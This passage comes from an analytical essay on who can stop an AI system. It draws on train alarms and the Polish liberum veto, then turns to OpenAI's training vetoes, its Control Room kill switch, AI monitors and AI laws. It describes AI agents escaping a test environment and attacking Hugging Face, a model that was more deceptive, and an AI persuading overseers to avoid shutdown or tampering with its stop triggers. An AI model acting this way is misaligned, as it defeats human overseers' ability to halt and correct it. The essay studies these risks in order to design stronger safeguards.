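Trips can also be dangerous. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a trip, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) estimates that about 1.9 in every 1,000 trips lead to a loss of outside power, which leaves the plant dependent on emergency generators. At that rate, 499 trips a year would cut off a reactor's outside power about once a year, while 41 trips a year would do so about once every 13 years.

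Frequent false trips can also weaken protection against real dangers. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a safety system may switch it off, temporarily or permanently. People can also learn to explain alarms away. Perez describes a 2014 chemical leak that killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, where operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar drainage problem. Overseers who have seen many harmless alerts from the same part of an AI system could likewise dismiss a serious one.

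### Brakes that any passenger can pull

Early British trains had separate compartments with no corridor between them, so a passenger in trouble couldn't reach the crew. After a man murdered a banker in one of these compartments in 1864, Parliament passed a law in 1868 requiring railways to give passengers a way to call the crew, but not a brake. Continuous brakes, which run the length of the train, later let a passenger's alarm stop the train. By 1933, the alarm handle carried an instruction to pull it to stop the train and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use.

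A stopped train can endanger the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop and, as under affirmative consent, treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

Just after midnight on 17 April 1948, a soldier pulled the emergency cord on a train near Winsford, in Cheshire, so that he could get off close to home. He had worked in a nearby signal box and thought the signals would protect the stationary train. But the signalman mistakenly reported the line clear and let through a postal train, which hit the stationary train and killed 24 people. The signalman's error caused the crash, but it would not have happened without the soldier's careless stop.

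Deliberate misuse is still common. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The malicious share of all alarms can't be calculated without a count of the genuine ones.

On modern trains, the effect of the passenger alarm depends on where the train is. At a platform it applies the brakes, but between stations the driver may continue to a place where passengers can get out safely. If a carriage catches fire in a tunnel, an immediate stop could leave hundreds of people in smoke with no easy way out, even if the next platform is only a minute away.

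The delay protects passengers from stopping in a bad place, but they have to trust a driver they can't see. In 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A decade later, about 100 people climbed out of a train at Clapham Common, also in London, in similar circumstances. The alarm worked both times, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it.

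An overseer whose objection sits unanswered in a queue may also take drastic action, such as cutting the power to a server. A company that delays a full shutdown should acknowledge the objection at once, say what will happen next, and limit the delay. Without a limit, an AI system could stay on by repeatedly persuading whoever controls the timing that it is a bad moment to stop.

Even a justified stop can cause a disaster if people don't know what the machine was keeping safe. On 5 July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Before letting five people halt the AI system that runs its network,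 a company should know which protections depend on that system and have backups ready.

### The liberum veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was a federation whose nobles elected its king and sent deputies to a parliament, the Sejm. From the mid-17th century, any deputy could end a session by calling "I do not allow!" This right, the liberum veto, rested on the idea that all nobles were equal, so no majority should bind a noble without his consent.

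The Sejm had long sought unanimity, and colleagues usually persuaded or pressured objectors into giving way. But in 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a session run past its time limit, and it ended without passing any laws. Some historians have suspected that he acted for a powerful magnate, Janusz Radziwiłł, though no evidence confirms it. In 1669, a deputy broke up a session before its time had run out, and in 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected a presiding officer.

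About 150 sessions met between 1573 and 1763. Around a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. The failures became more frequent late in the period, and only one session, in 1736, passed any laws during the 30-year reign of Augustus III. Obstruction without a formal veto ended some of the others.

A magnate or foreign ambassador who wanted to stop a tax, a larger army or a reform in the Polish parliament needed only one deputy willing to take money or obey a patron. If each of 170 deputies had an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one would accept was 82%. For a committee of five, it would be about 5%. Russia and Prussia, which benefited from a weak neighbour, paid deputies to use the veto and opposed attempts to abolish it.

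Each veto was also more destructive because the Sejm treated everything it passed in a session as a single package, so an objection to one law cancelled all the others. The Sejm held ordinary sessions only every two years, which left a long wait before anyone could try again.

### For and against the Polish veto

Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline. It left the state unable to raise enough money and troops while its neighbours built up their armies. Blocking new laws was therefore dangerous for Poland, even if it may look cautious. A company has the same problem if it relies on an AI system to defend its network and has no substitute when that system is off.

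Historians who defend the veto argue that it restrained the king and helped preserve limited government and religious tolerance when much of Europe had neither. It also gave minorities a bargaining position and encouraged compromise as long as deputies bargained in good faith. Some see the veto as a symptom of deeper problems, since rich magnates and foreign armies could have blocked reform under other rules too. Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, who presided over the 1652 session, wrote in defense of the veto that the wise are usually few and need protection from a foolish majority. Much the same argument supports letting any one overseer halt an AI system.

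Events at sessions where the veto didn't apply support part of this defence. The Sejm could meet as a "confederation", a special session that decided by majority. Russia, Prussia and Austria had it meet this way in 1773 to approve their first seizure of Polish land, so that no single deputy could block them. One deputy, Tadeusz Rejtan, resorted to lying down in a doorway in protest. At another such session, in 1793, Russian troops surrounded the building while the presiding officer asked the deputies to approve a treaty giving up land to Prussia. Nobody answered, and he took their silence as consent.

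Reformers also used a confederation for the Sejm that began in 1788, so no opponent could veto its work. Its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the following year and overturned the constitution, and by 1795 the three neighbouring powers had divided up the rest of the country. Majority rule did not last long enough to show whether it would have saved the Commonwealth. Abolishing the veto ended the bribing of lone deputies, but it also took away a minority's last means of stopping a majority acting under pressure.

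The confederations also show that a veto protects nobody if someone powerful can override it when it matters most. A company that lets any one overseer stop its AI system should therefore require every overseer's agreement to change that rule. Otherwise the system could bypass the most stubborn overseer by persuading three of the others to vote for a different rule.

### Honest error, carelessness and abuse

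Requiring a second objection works best against honest errors, because two people seldom make the same mistake independently in the same week. For the company's five overseers, it cut false shutdowns by a factor of 25. It also works against careless stops, unless people copy one another. A penalty can discourage carelessness too, but it has to spare honest mistakes. British railway rules do this by punishing only those who use an alarm "without reasonable cause".

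Requiring a second objection protects small groups from deliberate abuse better than large ones. If each member has a 1% chance of taking a bribe, the requirement lowers the chance of an abusive stop from about 5% to 0.1% in a group of five, but only from 82% to 51% in a group of 170. The benefit is much smaller if an attacker can pay enough to win over almost anybody, because a second objection then only doubles the cost of the bribes.

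Abuse also tends to persist. An honest overseer who raises a false alarm at one weekly review in 50 will almost never do so five weeks in a row, but a bribed one can object every week. So can an overseer who has found a real danger that the others keep missing. Repeated objections can therefore rule out random false alarms, but they don't show whether the overseer is corrupt or right.

The committee should not decide by itself whether an objector is acting in bad faith, because an AI system that had persuaded four overseers could also persuade them that the fifth was. An outside investigator could check the objector's evidence and financial interests while the objection stands. A company can make abuse less tempting by letting each objection stop only the work it concerns.

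### What sensors can teach human overseers

Engineers can require two signals partly because a plant cannot argue with its sensors. When one sensor signals danger, the others go on measuring as before. But when one overseer objects under a two-objection rule, the AI system only has to keep the other four from objecting too, and can direct all its arguments at them. It might also give them a plausible reason to distrust the objector. The sensor formulas therefore understate what a company gives up by requiring a second objection.

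Unlike sensors, overseers can explain their objections. A lone sensor reading gives engineers little to go on until they have tested the equipment, but an overseer can point to the log entry that caused the worry, and colleagues can check it directly. A lone objection with evidence that others can verify deserves more weight than a lone sensor signal, and the company could take more time to investigate it before restarting the system.

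An automatic trigger that pauses an AI system can't be persuaded, but someone can reprogram it. Perez recounts how investigators in 2017 found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to alter the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely, but it accidentally shut the plant down, which led to its discovery. An AI system should therefore have no access to the triggers that can stop it, and staff should investigate even a stop that looks like a malfunction.

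## Who can stop an AI system in practice

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that any one of several senior leaders should be able to veto a training run. Its rules for releasing a finished model are different. Laws on stopping AI systems usually don't specify who may do it.

### Vetoes over training

OpenAI proposed the veto two months after AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI wants the documentation to grow into a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants.

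Under OpenAI's proposals for safer training, each of the senior leaders who review a training run's safety case can veto the run, according to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. These leaders include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Before they review the safety case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI was still putting the proposals into practice. The proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

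This is close to affirmative consent with three overseers, but one of them, the research leader, is responsible for the training run and so may want it to go ahead. The table shows how often a dangerous run would continue if each leader independently missed 30% of dangers, and how often it would if the research leader always approved.

| | Any one of three can veto | Two of three must object |
|---|---|---|
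| All three judge independently | 2.7% | 22% |
| The research leader always approves | 9% | 51% |

The veto still works fairly well with one compliant member, whereas a majority rule would miss half the dangers. OpenAI also tries to reduce the conflict of interest. IT之家 reports that the leaders in charge of a run are held accountable for its safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews.

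A bigger weakness is that all three leaders read the same safety case, so if it is misleading, it may mislead all of them. The dissent is meant to prevent this, but its writer, like Challenger's engineers, has no veto.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that more than one level of management holds the power. Technical staff may see evidence that never reaches an executive. But if each veto holder independently raises a false alarm at one review in 50, three of them will halt a safe run at 5.9% of reviews, and adding 20 engineers raises that to 37%. A company could reduce the disruption by letting engineers order only a short pause.

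### Stopping a run that has already started

A veto at the start of a run doesn't help if the danger appears later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

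The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, whereas Challenger's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. But the wording can be read in two ways. If the security team is unsure and the research team is certain, a cautious reading would require a pause because the teams haven't settled the question. A looser reading would let the most confident team clear the alarm for all of them.

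According to 卜, the September guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. An AI system therefore gains nothing if the person on call is asleep. But once somebody acknowledges the alert, the run can continue until people decide to stop it, so persuasion matters again.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. With another 30 minutes for the teams to respond, a run could continue for about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.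 In September, the monitors flagged another model's connection to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An hour would still be too long if an agent could do serious damage in seconds.

Before OpenAI had these monitors, its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. No stopping rule helps if the people who could object don't know they have a reason to.

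### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for carrying out a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that tracks every research job that uses a model and cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identification number.
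2. The job sends this number with every request for output from a model.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If someone has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for that job.

The researcher's own code can keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes often, while requests to models pass through a few uniform channels. The 35-second delay comes from a cache that handles the large number of permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

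The Indian Express reports that if Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in November this safeguard already covered research on frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Control Room does not cover models that the public uses, but Raj notes that OpenAI has separate tools for taking those down.

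It is less clear who may give the order. ETV Bharat refers to "a person or monitoring system", and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* to a researcher or monitoring system. One instruction seems to be enough, but neither account identifies which employees may give it or who may restart the job afterwards. If any researcher can stop any job, OpenAI has an any-one-stops rule that covers all its researchers. If the researcher who owns the job can also restart it alone, an objector's stop may last only a few minutes.

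CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. A false alert should cause fairly little disruption, because the system can stop one job without affecting the others. But without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether people hesitate to use it.

### When the overseer is a monitor

The monitor that can send Control Room a stop order is an AI model. The Insider reports that such a monitor watches the training of every frontier model. A person's objection still stands if the monitor raises none, so the main risk is that people rely on the monitor too much.

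Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But it can also miss attacks. In tests for a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic ran the monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

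The monitoring caught each of the remaining 12 attacks in some trials but not others, so its success rate in a single trial must have been between 23% and 47%. Even at 23%, ten independent checks would have caught 93% of the attacks, but the ten trials together caught half. Running the same monitor repeatedly is like adding overseers who all have the same blind spot, so a different kind of check would probably add more protection than an eleventh trial. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

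A monitor's stop also protects little if the wrong person can undo it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways earlier tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

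Like the group leaders at NUMMI, that user wants the task finished. The user is also the only person the system has to persuade. This may be acceptable for low-risk tasks because it avoids long interruptions. For serious alerts, the company could require approval from someone who has no stake in the task.

### Holding back a release

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

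The advisory group can therefore be overruled even when it is unanimous. The board committee can stop a release, but OpenAI describes this as a power of the committee, not of each member. If the committee decides by majority, an AI system or an executive eager to release the model would need to persuade only enough members to prevent a majority for stopping it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. It states that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is weaker than a requirement to consult it.

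Objections from subordinates can still work. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Stopping the release was relatively easy because the predecessor was less than a month old and, as thezvi points out, the company could do without a new version. It is not clear from public accounts how many people objected or whether one of them could have stopped the release alone.

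Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two other leading developers, have used different arrangements. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. If both had to agree, either could hold up a release by refusing. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approved safety plans, so one member's objection might not have been enough to block approval. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these examples may be out of date.

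Most published policies are more specific about when a company should act than about who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including all three of these, that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold can act as an automatic objection, so no one needs the courage to raise one. But somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed it, and that person can be persuaded too.

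### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor, looked for stops in records of about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different companies coded each incident independently, under a protocol he had set in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop.

Perez found that when a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. If a company gives five people a veto over an AI agent, its main problem may therefore be making the agent stop when one of them objects.

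The 80% figure can't be read as the share of dangerous systems that people fail to stop, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out many of the successes. If someone shuts a system down before it does any harm, there may be no incident to record. Some reports may also omit a stop that happened. The coding adds uncertainty, because the two language models may have made the same mistakes. They are probably more reliable at finding a stop in a written report than at judging whether one would have been possible. The figures also don't show how many people had the right to stop each system, so they can't be used to compare voting rules.

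People with no authority over an AI system can sometimes stop what it is doing. In the July incident, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but could not switch them off.

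### Who holds the trigger in law

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, so a frontier model is not automatically included. The company that builds the system must make oversight possible, and under Article 26 the organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation assigns several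 people, it must still decide whether any one of them can stop the system alone.

Article 14 does require agreement for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block the action by refusing. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt. The rule applies to each match and not to the whole system, so a mistaken refusal does little harm, which may make it easier to require that both people agree.

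Perez wrote in October 2026 that the US Congress had not created any general power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to the software company Unleash, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a frontier developer to slow or shut down a model, and would require developers to keep the technical means to obey. This would add one powerful overseer outside the company without giving anyone inside it a veto.

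State laws on AI mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Courts might also be able to stop an AI system. thezvi reports that in September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. A judge who granted such a request would be a single overseer with no share in the company's profits, but would have little time to learn how the system works.

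### One directive, two models withdrawn

The US government used export controls to stop two frontier models in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

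Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from both models. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

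Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. The fix suggests the government had identified a real weakness, but it doesn't show whether the models needed to be off while Anthropic worked on the filter. It is therefore hard to say whether this was a false shutdown.

The stop was also much wider than the order, which applied to foreign nationals. Americans lost access too, including organisations that could have used Mythos 5 to protect their networks. Toyota can stop one segment of an assembly line because it built the line in segments. An AI company that wants to limit the disruption from an objection would similarly need a way to block just one group of users, one tool or one type of request.

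OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 the same month after the government asked it to. It complied under protest, and Perez explains that the request rested on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive had stated explicitly that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. In both cases, one objection from the government was enough in practice, although no law had set out when it should be enough.

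### Naming the people who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish who can stop the training or use of a system. An adequate answer would include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI's training veto meets part of this test. The company has paused training twice, for two weeks over the summer and again in September. But it has identified the roles with the veto rather than named people, and it has not published how many objections its leaders have raised or what happened to those objections.

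They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. A company that never stops anything may have timid overseers, or overseers whose early questions led the developers to fix the danger. The count of stops is zero in both cases, so a count of changed decisions would help to tell them apart.

Giving each decision a single owner fits awkwardly with a rule that lets any one overseer halt the system. An owner who must answer for an approval has good reason to be careful. But if the owner can overrule the other overseers, their vetoes lose their value, so each objection should stand whatever the owner decides.

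Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask questions, issue warnings or publish what they find, but can't stop a system. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. This access would let evaluators check a system's account of itself, which helps guard against persuasion, but it wouldn't let them stop the system. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication, which one company can do without waiting for its rivals. Later, contracts would give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system, and laws would make the arrangement permanent.

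Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. Authorities would also have emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. This could protect against a persuasive system because the people at each point may see different evidence and have different employers. But stopping the agent at one point may leave it running elsewhere, as when a cloud company shuts down its own servers while copies continue on another company's. When an agent is spread across companies in this way, one objection is enough to stop it only if everyone else who runs part of it has agreed in advance to act on that objection.

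### Chips that need several keys

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, consider building the agreement into the hardware, so that the chips for a very large training run would work only after several parties had given digital approval. This is similar to the program described by Critch and Krueger, which needs several passwords. Sastry, Heim and colleagues compare it to the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

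A single approval at the start would not let anybody stop the run later. The permission would have to expire, so that the chips kept requesting a new one, as OpenAI's inference engines do with Control Room. The parties could then halt a run without the developer's cooperation, even if the AI system had persuaded everyone who worked there.

Sastry and colleagues warn that each holder of a veto would gain considerable power. A government with a veto could refuse to approve a rival country's training run for reasons unrelated to safety, or demand a concession in return for approval. If ten parties held vetoes and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing for these reasons, they would block about 65% of safe runs. Requiring two refusals to block a run would reduce this to about 26%, but a party that had found a real danger would then need to persuade another to refuse. Governments that expect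 to face this choice may prefer to keep control of their own chips, and a veto can't stop a run on chips outside the agreement.
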